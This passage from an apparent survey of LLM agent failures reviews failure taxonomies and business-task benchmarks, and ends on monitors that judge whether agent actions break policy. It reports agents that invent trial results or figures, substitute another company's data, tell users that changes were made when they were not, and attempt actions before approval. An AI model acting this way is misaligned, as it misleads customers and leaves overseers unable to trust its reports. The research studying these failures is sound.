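The table lists the 14 modes and each one's share of all failures found in just over 200 traces, according to the April 2025 version of the paper. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.

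| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues (41.8%) | Disobeys the task specification: ignores a requirement | 11.0% |
| | Disobeys the role specification: acts outside its assigned role | 0.5% |
| | Step repetition: repeats completed work | 17.1% |
| | Loss of conversation history: loses earlier context | 3.3% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions: does not recognise that the task is finished | 9.8% |
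| Inter-agent misalignment (36.9%) | Conversation reset: restarts a dialogue unexpectedly | 2.3% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification: proceeds on a wrong assumption | 11.7% |
| | Task derailment: drifts away from the goal | 7.2% |
| | Information withholding: does not pass on something another agent needs | 1.7% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 0.2% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch: does something other than what it reasoned | 14.0% |
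| Task verification (21.3%) | Premature termination: stops before the task is done | 7.8% |
| | No or incomplete verification: skips checks or makes superficial ones | 6.8% |
| | Incorrect verification: checks the work but reaches a wrong verdict | 6.7% |

Anyone quoting these shares should say which version of the paper they come from. An earlier count, still shown in one of the paper's diagrams, put the three groups at 37%, 31% and 31%, so task verification's share fell by about a third between counts.

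Some failure modes are also hard to tell apart. If an agent lacks a fact it needs, it may have ignored the message containing that fact, the message may have dropped out of its context, or another agent may have withheld the fact. Each cause needs a different fix. Some pairs of modes often occurred together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated judge might confuse them.

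Their own judge was OpenAI's o1, given the definitions and some worked examples. Its kappa against the experts was 0.77 with the examples and 0.58 without them. It found 77% of the failures the experts marked, and 83% of its flags were correct. This test used the five traces from the last round, or 70 yes-or-no decisions if the judge checked each mode once per trace. The judge then labelled the rest of the collection, so the shares in the table partly reflect its labelling tendencies.

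### A case from investment banking

*BankerToolBench* applies a similar procedure to office work. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) developed this benchmark with 502 current and former investment bankers. Its 100 tasks are requests a senior banker might send a junior one, such as modelling a takeover in a spreadsheet or preparing slides for a client. The agent receives a folder of files, along with tools for looking up market data and US company filings. Bankers took five hours per task on average, and up to 21 hours.

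Bankers wrote a grading rubric for each task, with an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria weighted by importance. An LLM judge applies the rubric, and it can open the files and inspect spreadsheet formulas. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested, earned about 58% of the available marks. Only 16% of its results reached the score that Lau and colleagues treat as nearly good enough to send. Twenty-one bankers rated work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found none of it ready to send without changes.

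The rubric identifies faults in the finished files, so Lau and colleagues used GPT-5.4's traces to find where those faults began. A language model read each failing trace and described, in its own words, the earliest step at which the agent did something clearly wrong. The researchers then clustered these descriptions, reviewed the clusters by hand, and wrote rules for what each category includes and excludes. Finally, a language model assigned each description to a category.

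| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and formula generation | 41% | A script for a one-page slide about Zoom crashed because it used a function that does not exist. The agent deleted the line and declared the task complete. The slide scored 11 out of 100. |
| Reasoning and logic | 27% | The agent added the cost savings from a merger to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses. |
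| Retrieval and persistence | 18% | Four of five requests for company filings failed. The error message named a tool that lists the available filings, but the agent repeated the failed request four times and then finished with one document. |
| Grounding and fabrication | 13% | The agent found no filings on a drug that it had to include in a comparison, so it made up specific trial results. |

The largest category also includes faults that cause no error message. For a financial model of Datadog buying PagerDuty, the agent did all the calculations in a Python script and pasted the results into the spreadsheet as fixed numbers, so a banker who changed the purchase price would see nothing else change. The agent had written a function for inserting formulas but never used it. The file scored 22 out of 100. Only 2.3% of GPT-5.4's tool calls failed, the lowest rate of the nine models, so a company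 that monitored only error messages would have missed much of the problem.

These shares count only the first clear mistake in each run. A run in which the agent gives up on a search and then invents the missing figure may be counted under retrieval, so the 13% is not the share of runs that contain invented data. The breakdown also covers only one model, so it cannot show whether other models fail differently.

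Lau and colleagues published agreement figures for the grading but not for these four categories. Two bankers agreed on 84.6% of 1,356 rubric decisions. Their kappa was lower, at 0.69, because about half of the decisions would have matched by chance. The LLM judge matched the bankers' final consensus in 88.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76. Judging where a piece of work first went wrong is harder than judging whether a slide uses the right colours, so these figures don't show that the shares in the table are reliable.

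Lau and colleagues suspected that many of the errors occurred because the models lacked knowledge bankers take for granted. To test this, they added definitions, conventions and typical lines of reasoning to the prompts. Scores rose, which supports their explanation.

### Different labels for the same run

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied 170 failed traces from customer service, cloud incidents, web research and other work. Annotators marked every failure in a trace and then picked the critical one, the first from which the agent did not recover. Only that failure determines the run's category. In long tasks, this leaves out most failures. The 44 traces from Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks, contained 295 failures, of which only 44 were critical.

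AgentRx sorts failures into nine categories. In five of them the agent makes the mistake: it ignores instructions or a plan, invents information, makes an invalid tool call, misreads a tool's output, or misunderstands what the user wants. In the other four, the cause is at least partly outside the agent: the request lacks information, no tool exists for the task, a safety or access rule blocks the agent, or the system has a fault. Three annotators labelled 30 traces, and their average agreement (kappa) was 0.89.

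Four of the nine categories have no equivalent in MAST: invalid tool calls, missing tools, blocks and system faults. When Barke and colleagues ran their automated version on 1,022 traces from the MAST collection, 7.6% received one of these labels. These categories matter more in other settings. Blocks accounted for 20.5% of the critical failures in Magentic-One, and system faults for 14.3% in Flash, an agent system that handles cloud incidents.

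The automated version is much less reliable than the human annotators. Even in the best configuration, GPT-5 as the judge chose the same category as the annotators in 46 to 66% of cases, depending on the setting. The annotators attributed a third of 39 failed retail runs by GPT-4o on τ-bench to missing information in the request, the most common cause they found. The judge identified none of these cases in the breakdown that Barke and colleagues published, so a retailer relying on it would overlook incomplete requests as a cause of failure.

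A third taxonomy sorts failures by the ability the agent lacked. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, analyses about 10,000 traces from seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, on four benchmarks. It distinguishes failures of planning and action, of monitoring, and of evaluating the outcome, and links each type to skills such as tracking state, self-correction and following policy. This helps developers who train models because it suggests which skill to train. It is less useful for deciding whether the model is at fault. Cemri and colleagues raised one system's success rate by changing its design while keeping the same model, so a failure can reflect the scaffold as much as a missing ability.

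The refund to the wrong Maria Lopez might receive these labels:

| Taxonomy | What it labels | Possible label for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Every failure mode present in the trace | Disobeys the task specification; no or incomplete verification |
| BankerToolBench | The first clearly wrong step | Reasoning and logic, though no category fits well |
| AgentRx | The first failure without recovery | Failure to follow instructions or a plan |
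| TRACE | The ability the agent lacked | Weak policy adherence |

All of these labels are defensible, so percentages from different taxonomies cannot be compared. If one paper reports 20% "planning failures" for one model and another reports 30% for a second model, the gap may come entirely from the definitions. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) combined 27 papers into six clusters, ranging from errors in tool calls to faults in the tests themselves. Such a synthesis still shows which problems keep recurring.

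### Papers against bug reports

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) applies one taxonomy of 65 failure types to 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. It also records the stage of work at which each failure arose and the capability it involved.

| | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| **Type:** external tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
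| **Type:** agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| **Type:** planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| **Type:** agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| **Stage:** carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| **Capability:** reasoning | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| **Capability:** taking actions | 17.4% | 65.5% |

The papers suggest improving planning and reasoning, while the bug reports suggest repairing tools and connections. Li and colleagues caution that this contrast may reflect what people notice and report rather than how often each kind of failure occurs. That seems likely, because developers file a report when software crashes, but a poor plan that leads to a mediocre answer produces no error message. Benchmarks also usually run in controlled environments where outside services rarely fail. A company therefore can't tell from either collection what share of its own failures will be of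 each kind.

The labels were also harder to agree on than MAST's. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. After the researchers revised their rules, two people labelled 150 records from GitHub and 80 from papers, with kappas between 0.61 and 0.79 depending on the question. These are lower than MAST's 0.88, but the sample was much larger, and the labellers had to choose the failure type from 65 options.

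By mapping their types to MAST, Li and colleagues also estimated that 63% of the GitHub records and 67% of those from papers belong to types with no equivalent in MAST. When they inspected 50 GitHub records one by one, they put the share at 78%, but this check agreed with the mapping on only 36 of the 50. Barke and colleagues found a much lower share, 7.6%, largely because they tested MAST's own traces, and a taxonomy fits best the data it was built from.

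A fair comparison of two models therefore needs failures collected from the same tasks, in the same way, with the same tools. It should also separate the agent's mistakes from failures caused by its surroundings. Li and colleagues attributed 47.5% of the GitHub failures to causes outside the agent, such as a service that was down, and a different model would probably have had many of the same failures.

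### How many traces are enough?

If a failure mode occurs in a share p of failed runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n traces is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure mode at least once, a reviewer needs to read 59 traces of failed runs if the mode occurs in 5% of failures, and 299 if it occurs in 1%. Saturation, the point at which new traces stop revealing new modes, is therefore weaker evidence of a complete list than it sounds. A mode that occurs in 3% of failures has a 40% chance of not appearing in 30 traces, so it could still be undiscovered even if the last 30 contained nothing new.

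A much larger collection shows how strongly this depends on the tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates, in which several open models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Errors in calculating or representing numbers occurred in 25.9% of the failed debates about financial questions, but in only 2.7% of the others. By the formula, a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error requires ten traces of failed financial debates, or 110 traces of the others. A company that builds its taxonomy from support tickets could easily miss a common error in its finance department.

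Pitre and colleagues report that the broad categories settled relatively quickly as they added traces. This is partly because they specified the six broadest categories at the start and derived only the finer ones from the data. About 29% of the categories they checked each covered less than 5% of the collection, and small samples tend to miss categories that rare.

Language models make such large collections affordable. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 62.5 hours on 170 traces, whereas Pitre and colleagues estimate that the models used to build their taxonomy cost roughly $13 to $24. To check the taxonomy, three people who had not seen it described the errors in each of 200 failed debates. Its detailed categories covered 93.4% of the errors they noted.

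Detecting a failure mode once is also much easier than comparing how often it occurs in two models. If it appears in 3 of 100 failures for one model and 6 of 100 for another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even a common failure mode may have little to do with the outcome. Pitre and colleagues had a language model look for errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcomes, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. Agents kept a wrong reading of the question despite being corrected in 60% of failed debates, but in only 8% of successful ones. The instructions for labelling failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, which may have inflated the figures for those debates, so Pitre and colleagues interpret only large gaps. This gap is wide enough to make the wrong reading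 a much better target for repair than reasoning errors in general.

### Similar rates, different cases

The most direct test of category labels used maths problems. For *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had twelve models solve word problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, then looked for one kind of failure, in which the model mentions a required detail and later drops or misuses it. The refund agent would show the same pattern if it wrote "match by email address" and then ignored the addresses.

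Native speakers reviewed 179 of the solutions. They and the judge almost always agreed on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but their agreement on whether a wrong answer showed this failure was barely better than chance (kappa 0.09). The category was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first (kappa 0.66) on the cases where they reached a clear verdict. The problem was mainly the judge's instructions. When Beesetty gave the same model the human reviewers' instructions, its kappa against the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

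This disagreement was much less visible in the overall rates. The judge applied the label 1.81 times as often as the native speakers. Much of the excess came from two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost an essential clause, so the models were solving a different problem from the one in the answer key. Without those two problems, the ratio was only 1.17, and someone who saw just the totals might have assumed that the judge and the native speakers were flagging the same solutions. Likewise, the labellers in the second kappa example report similar rates of 10% and 7%, yet they agree on just 2 of the 15 traces that either of them flagged.

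Similar totals therefore don't prove that a judge is reliable enough to compare models. The judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of writing than on another's, which would create a false difference between the models. Its mistakes also mislead developers who read the flagged traces to find out what to fix.

Forcing each failure into a single category adds another source of error. In Beesetty's data, 50.1% of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, and the software assigned whichever it tested first. The share of failures in the main category ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the order of the tests. With one order, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 appeared to have the same main weakness. Swapping two tests changed DeepSeek's main weakness but not Claude's. AgentRx also assigns one category per run, although its annotators use a checklist of yes-or-no questions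 to settle ambiguous cases.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates between models: report how often categories overlap, repeat the classification with the tests in a different order, have independent people label a shared sample, and trace any systematic disagreement back to the individual cases. Reordering the tests takes almost no extra work because it reuses verdicts the judge has already given. Beesetty found the faulty translations, which the judge had been counting as reasoning failures, by tracing disagreements back to individual cases.

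## How do agents go wrong with business data and records?

Most business tasks start with the agent looking up a customer, an order or a set of sales figures. Many end with it changing a record, for example by issuing a refund or setting a new due date. A wrong figure often causes no error message, so nobody notices until someone relies on it, while a wrong update changes someone's account straight away.

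### Reading files and databases

The most detailed evidence on reading failures comes from the 900 traces that Roig read by hand in 2025. They cover ten tasks from KAMI, the benchmark of file and database work described earlier. For each task, Roig sampled 30 runs by each of three open models: IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The scaffold stopped a run after 20 model outputs, and a program graded the resulting files. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30.

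| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create two files in a folder that does not exist yet | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Create a tree of folders and files | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Copy two lines from a long text file | 24 | 29 | 27 |
| Copy seven lines from a longer one | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Spreadsheet file: count customers and average their ages | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Four spreadsheet files: answer six questions | 1 | 2 | 20 |
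| Four spreadsheet files, three irrelevant: answer one question | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| Database: answer one question from two of four tables | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Database: answer six questions from the same tables | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Database: answer one question from three of six tables | 19 | 19 | 20 |

Roig describes four recurring patterns, one of which is acting before inspecting. The simplest database task asked about orders from one region. Granite typically began by querying a table called "orders", but the table was actually called "enterprise_orders". In its successful runs, it responded to the error by listing the tables, guessed some column names, got another error, and then read the schema, the database's own description of its tables and columns. In the failed runs, it kept guessing, or dropped the region from its query and reported a figure covering all regions. It succeeded in 13 of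 30 runs, and in all 30 when an added instruction told it to start with the schema. DeepSeek read the schema without being told to and succeeded in every run.

A query with a wrong value usually runs without an error, unlike one with a wrong table name. Granite sometimes searched for the region "SW" without checking how regions appear in the database, found no matching orders and reported zero. DeepSeek made the same kind of mistake in the spreadsheet task with six questions. In all ten of its failed runs, it looked at only the first few lines of each file, then made errors such as counting every order that was not "active" as inactive or including the Northeast and Southeast when asked about the East.

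Agents also replace missing data with plausible substitutes. Some questions in the longer database task were about a company that had no records, and the expected answer was 0. In some runs, DeepSeek searched for the company, found that it wasn't there, and then used the figures of a company with a similar name. In others, it removed the company from the query and reported the total for all companies. Llama also substituted similar names. DeepSeek succeeded in 14 of the 30 runs and Llama in 13, but guessed values also caused many of the failures.

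Roig suspects that training models to be helpful causes the substitutions, but did not test this. With a hint to read the schema first and answer 0 if the company was missing, DeepSeek's success rate over 240 runs rose from 52.9% to 87.5%. The original task did not specify what to do about a missing company, and the agent had nobody to ask, so zero was not the only sensible response. But reporting one company's figures under another company's name is wrong on any reading of the task. DeepSeek's output often mentioned the swap, but a manager who opened only the results file would see an ordinary number.

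Irrelevant data can also mislead an agent. In the last database task, the orders table already held the revenue from each order, and an unneeded products table held base prices. All three models sometimes multiplied revenue by base price, which caused all ten of DeepSeek's failures. In four of Granite's 11 failures, the agent read the schema, decided that an essential table was missing and saved an empty answer.

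Roig concludes that extra tables confuse even large models. The three models scored nearly the same, which suggests that size helped little, but the evidence that the extra tables caused the error is weaker. Roig did not run the same question without them, and an ambiguous column name could have caused the error by itself. DeepSeek also succeeded in every run of the spreadsheet task with three irrelevant files. Llama succeeded in 21 runs of that task but only 2 runs of the task with six questions instead of one, so the additional questions were a much bigger problem for it than the irrelevant files.

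The remaining pattern is a breakdown in the agent's output. In one of the easiest tasks, Granite left out the closing bracket of a tool call, so the scaffold could not read it. An error message pointed to the format, but Granite tried 19 more times and never added the bracket. Llama more often fell into loops. In 14 of its 28 failures on the six spreadsheet questions, it started repeating text endlessly while correcting its code. In another run it gave up on its code, made up a "hypothetical" result of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5, and saved that as the answer.

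Granite did worst on spreadsheets, succeeding in only 3 of 90 runs, mostly because it read the file and estimated the totals instead of calculating them with code. It did better with databases, for which it had dedicated query tools. For spreadsheets, it had to infer that it could use a general tool for running Python code. Roig advises companies to give agents tools whose purpose is obvious.

Roig also argues that an agent's ability to recover from errors predicts its success better than getting things right the first time. Llama's results on customer ages support this. In 21 of its 22 successful runs, it first guessed a wrong column name, and its code returned an average age of 0.0. It corrected the code after reading this impossible figure in its output. But DeepSeek got a perfect score on the first database question by checking before it acted, so it had little to recover from. Roig's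 argument is plausible but unproven, because it rests on three models and the only measure of recovery is Roig's own ratings.

The success counts are reliable because a program produced them. Roig, who works for the company behind KAMI, labelled the patterns alone, so they depend on one person's judgement. Roig also tried using language models to analyse the traces, but some of their convincing findings turned out to be wrong when checked. All three models tested date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so we can infer little about current models from their success rates.

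### Changing records

In *ONE SUCCESS ISN'T RELIABILITY*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe Thinkingbox, which tests agents that have to change records as well as read them. Its 507 tasks come from retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer or employee and gives more details when the agent asks. After each run, a program compares the company's records with the required state. The run fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra, but the agent can use any method to reach that state.

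The researchers ran every task 20 times with each model and sorted the failures into four types. The table shows some of the 14 general-purpose models. The last four columns are shares of each model's failed runs.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Unrecovered tool problem | No change made | Wrong change made | Incomplete resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
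| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 89.6% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 97.0% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 84.8% | 1.1% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 78.6% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 69.8% | 0.8% | 4.7% | 24.7% |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 67.4% | 3.9% | 27.8% | 0.9% |

The largest category, which Li and colleagues call "tool usage", covers badly written calls as well as any run in which the agent failed to recover from an error, an unmet precondition or a search that found nothing. In one case, an employee who could only view an internal application asked for permission to edit it. The agent got an error when it tried to grant the permission. It should have removed the old permission first, granted the new one and recorded the change in a support ticket. It did none of this and told the employee that his access had been updated.

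An agent can appear to serve a customer well without making a required change to a record. One customer asked about her ticket for a parcel that was marked as delivered but had never arrived. The agent found the ticket and told her it was open, and she replied that this solved her problem. Company policy required such tickets to be put on hold while the carrier investigated, but the agent never did this.

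An agent makes a wrong change when it makes a tool call that works as intended but that it should not have made. A car insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210. The agent looked up her history and found two payment arrangements in the past year, the maximum for her type of account, but gave her a third anyway. The refund to the wrong Maria Lopez would also belong in this category, because every tool call in that run succeeded.

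An incomplete resolution is a run in which the agent acts but leaves the customer's request unsettled. For example, one customer wanted a refund or a discount on a mixer that was stuck with the carrier. The agent opened a ticket, marked it solved although the parcel was still missing, and ended the conversation with the fragment "In the meantime?"

Each failed run gets only one label, so the shares need some care. The mixer case also contained a wrong change, since the ticket should have been on hold, but a fixed order of priority put the run under incomplete resolution. Runs labelled as tool problems can also contain wrong changes. Li and colleagues describe the labels as observable signs rather than unique causes, so the 96.4% for Claude Opus 5 does not mean that it is bad at using tools.

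Newer models make wrong changes without any sign of trouble in a much smaller share of all runs. o3-pro, a model from 2025, failed 80.7% of its runs, and 27.8% of those failures were wrong changes, so about 22% of all its runs ended in a wrong change. The same calculation gives about 3% for GPT-5.4 and less than 1% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Newer models are not always better overall, as GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often than GPT-5.4.

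Agents with similar scores on single runs can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one percentage point apart on single runs, but when the tasks were repeated, Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of them every time and GPT-5.4 completed 30.6% (a measure called pass^20). Kimi-K3 completed 17.6% every time and Qwen3.8-27B completed 10.9%, although Qwen completed 89.4% at least once.

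Claude Opus 5 is more consistent than GPT-5.4 because its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. It completed nearly half of the tasks every time and averaged about 36% on the rest. A company could find out which kinds of request the model can't handle and send those to staff. That is harder with GPT-5.4, which succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 60% of the tasks.

### Rejected calls and other customers' records

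An agent should also leave other people's records alone. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested this as part of a benchmark from the business software company Salesforce. Its 555 tasks involve work such as returns, payments, bookings and support cases. Each task has its own checks, which can cover the agent's actions, their details and order, the reply to the customer and the final records. A run succeeds only if it passes every check.

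Sixteen models ran the tasks in the same scaffold, which gave the agent only the tools for one type of request at a time. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 83.6%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 82.7%, and the lowest score was 64.3%. The tasks are fairly short, and models averaged between two and eight tool calls per task. Over three rounds, Gemini averaged 85.5% and completed 78.2% of the tasks in all three.

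All 16 models failed most often by not successfully completing a required action, which accounted for 54 of Gemini's 91 failures. This is partly due to the scoring rule, which counted a run as an action failure if it failed an action check, whatever other checks it failed. But the best model also did worse on actions when the checks were scored separately, passing 89.8% of the checks on its actions and 92.3% of those on its replies.

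In 165 tasks, the checks also covered prohibited actions: calling a certain tool, using another person's details in a call, or changing a protected record. Agents respected all of these prohibitions in 91.2% of runs, but only 66.8% of runs passed every check. Of the 876 failed runs, 644 broke no prohibition but failed at the permitted part of the work. In the other 232, agents did or attempted something forbidden.

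This rate combines all three kinds of prohibition, and only 45 tasks checked that a protected record was unchanged, so it does not measure how often agents damage other customers' records. It also counts forbidden calls that the tool rejected, which did no harm. But an agent can also obey a prohibition simply by doing too little. Nemotron Super 3 had the highest compliance rate, 95.2%, but it made the fewest tool calls and ranked 14th overall. Banerjee and colleagues add that the scaffold may not have offered the forbidden tool at the relevant moment.

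A rejected call doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed. In one trace, a customer asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to transfer $1,000 from an account that held $180. The agent checked the transfer before making it, and the check failed for lack of funds. The agent explained this to the customer, who said she had meant $50. It then checked the new amount and transferred it, as a company would want.

In a $15.50 checkout, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the payment, sent the receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the sale, all without an error. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned. In response, the agent wrongly told the customer that it had made up its earlier results, and ran the whole checkout again. The customer paid twice and received 310 points.

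The run passed the checks on actions, details, order and reply. Only the check on the loyalty balance showed the second payment, and without it this run would have been another corrupt success. The LLM judge of the replies also did not flag the contradiction between the agent's denial and its earlier statements.

In a run outside the main comparison, Grok 4.6 mishandled a rejection in another way. The customer only wanted to know the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN it did not need, and the simulated customer invented one. The agent tried the PIN 18 times and was rejected each time. Between attempts, it looked up the order and found that it had been delivered, but it did not tell the customer before the run reached its ten-minute limit. The simulator contributed to the failure by supplying a PIN when it should not have, but a real customer might also misremember one.

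### Approvals, funds and outdated rules

Some business rules have to hold at particular times. A payment needs approval before it goes out, and an account may have to keep a minimum balance throughout the day. A final database that looks correct can't show whether the agent followed such rules, so *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole history of a run. Its 50 tasks are based on procedures at a large payments company and are much longer than those in CRM-Agent-Bench. The reference solutions average 112 agent tool calls.

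In one task, a customer had to pay an accountant $60 immediately and $40 by minute 2, while keeping at least $20 in the account at all times. The account held $60. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash paid the $60 at once and left the account empty. A refund of $18.66 and a correction of $50 then came in, the agent paid the remaining $40, and the account ended with $28.66. Both payments were on time and the final balance was above the minimum, but the agent had broken the $20 rule with its first payment.

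The right amount of money can also arrive too late. Another task required a $50 fee for a ten-minute review that had to finish by minute 19. The money was in a $60 reserve that the agent could release starting at minute 8. A free release took ten minutes, so the review would have finished too late. An immediate release for $10 left the required $50, but one for $10.01 left a cent too little. Only the $10 release worked, and the agent first needed the customer's consent to a higher fee limit.

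The evaluation requires the agent to reach the customer's goal, follow the rules along the way, and leave protected items alone. The table shows how often six of the ten models met these requirements. Claude Opus 5 ran each task once, and the others ran each task three times.

| Model | Goal reached | Rules followed | Protected items intact | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 64.0% |
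| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 79.3% | 87.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.0% |

The strongest models rarely reached the goal by breaking a rule. Claude Opus 5 never did so in its 50 runs, although it often did on the patient-advocacy cases of BABA-Bench. The share of successful runs that involve violations therefore varies widely between benchmarks. In BizAgentBench, models mainly struggled to finish the task, and to do so consistently. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on only 40% of the tasks.

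Weaker models broke more rules. Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal but broke a rule in 14 of 150 runs, and in eight of these it tried to carry out a request before the customer had approved it. The tool blocked these attempts, so no money moved. Zhao and colleagues still count each attempt as a violation, which is reasonable because another company's tool might not have blocked it.

Agents also had to work out which rules applied. The environment contains 789 documents, including outdated instructions and rules for similar products. An old document can still be relevant, since an expired insurance policy can still cover an accident that happened while it was in force. In one task, a search about matching tax payments to the right periods ranked a document for a different product first. The agent opened it and another document for that product, although neither applied. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read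 an average of 20 documents per run, while the reference solutions needed about five.

To measure how much this mattered, Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the right documents at the start. Its success rate rose from 43.3% to 50.0%, a difference of about three tasks, which could be chance. The rate rose to 70.0% when they instead put everything the customer knew into the opening request, including facts the agent normally had to ask for and remember over a long run. In these tasks, the agent apparently had more trouble getting the right information from the customer than finding the right rule.

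### Which failures have faded?

Malformed calls and runaway text have become rare in the stronger models. In the main comparison of CRM-Agent-Bench, only two of 8,880 runs by 16 models ended in an error because the model called a tool that did not exist, and none timed out. In BizAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received about two error messages per run in 191 tool calls. Small models still struggle. Qwen3.5-9B received 102 error messages in 187 calls, mostly because it tried to open records it was not allowed to see.

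Agents still repeat actions unproductively, though in a milder form. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated an average of 16 database reads per run and got the same content as before. Some of these reads may have been deliberate checks, but failed runs averaged more of them (18.5) than successful ones (13.7). An agent can also get stuck while writing valid calls, as the 18 rejected PINs show.

Poor recovery remains a problem. The best models in Thinkingbox still failed at least a third of their runs, and nearly all of those failures involved a tool error or an unsuccessful search that the model did not overcome. This fits Roig's emphasis on recovery, but the failure category is too broad to show that better recovery alone would have made the runs succeed.

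It is less clear whether guessed values and substituted companies have become rarer. The newer benchmarks do not measure such errors separately, and their agents use different tools and instructions. A company that relies on an agent for reports could test for these mistakes by asking it about a customer or region that does not exist.

### The same action, allowed or forbidden

Many of these mistakes can't be detected from the action alone. A $12 refund to account 2087 is correct if the customer's email address belongs to that account, and wrong if it belongs to account 1041. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a monitoring system can spot such violations, rather than how often agents commit them.

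The core of the test is 100 pairs of traces. Both traces in a pair have the same task and the same final action, but the earlier steps make the action a violation in one trace and harmless in the other. The pairs cover four reasons why an action can become forbidden:

- Information builds up: an agent submits a review form to a marketing partner. The form is harmless if it contains overall statistics, but not if it combines customers' identities with their purchases.
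- The destination changes: an agent sends an order notification, either to the verified contact for that order or to someone else.
- Approval is missing: an agent publishes a promotion that someone has or has not approved.
- The goal shifts: the agent's work has drifted away from what the user authorised.

GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, detected 9% of the violations when it saw only the final action and the policy. It detected 96% when it also had the earlier steps and relevant records, and first had to work out what the document contained, where it was going and who had approved it. It correctly accepted 94% of the harmless versions. Four other models gave similar results, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only 82% of the harmless versions.

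The 9% is largely a result of the study's design. A judge that sees only the final action has the same information about both traces in a pair, so it cannot tell them apart. The figure reflects how readily the judge flags such actions, not its detection rate in ordinary business traffic. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the cases to look harmless in isolation. A judge can separate the pairs when it has the history, which is the more useful finding.

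Having the history is not enough. A rule-based monitor that could see the earlier steps but did not work out the resulting state still missed 92% of the violations. GuardAgent, a more elaborate system that reasons about the whole run, missed 39%. The judge in the main experiment also had approval records and labels for sensitive data, so a company whose logs leave these out could not expect the same results.

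Cong and colleagues then audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent at an online retailer. The agent wrote promotional emails, read customer data and sent campaigns to an outside marketing platform. It did well by the usual measures: its task success rate was 92%, and 8% of its runs had violations in their outcomes. But the researchers put its "residual risk" at 61%. In a typical case, the agent took the routine step of sending a draft campaign to the outside platform, but internal pricing information had been added to the draft during earlier steps.

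The two rates differ partly because the usual measure counts only violations that have already had an effect, while the audit also counts actions that would break a rule if carried out. To confirm these, the researchers replayed each flagged action in an isolated copy of the system and applied fixed rules to the result. Cong and colleagues define residual risk as the share of risky runs in which a violation remains, so the 61% is a share of those runs, not of all the agent's actions.

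The audit reviewed actions after they happened and blocked none, so it cannot show how much harm such monitoring would prevent. It covers one agent at one unnamed company. Checking an action costs about $0.003 and typically takes less than half a second, so neither cost nor delay would be a major obstacle. Cong and colleagues suggest checking actions with external effects, such as sending a campaign, before they happen, and reviewing internal actions later or by sampling.

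## Why do agents stop at the wrong time or report success that did not happen?

The agent that refunded the wrong Maria Lopez then told the intended customer that her money was on its way. The scaffold ended the run because that message contained no tool call, and it did not check whether the message was true.

### How a run ends

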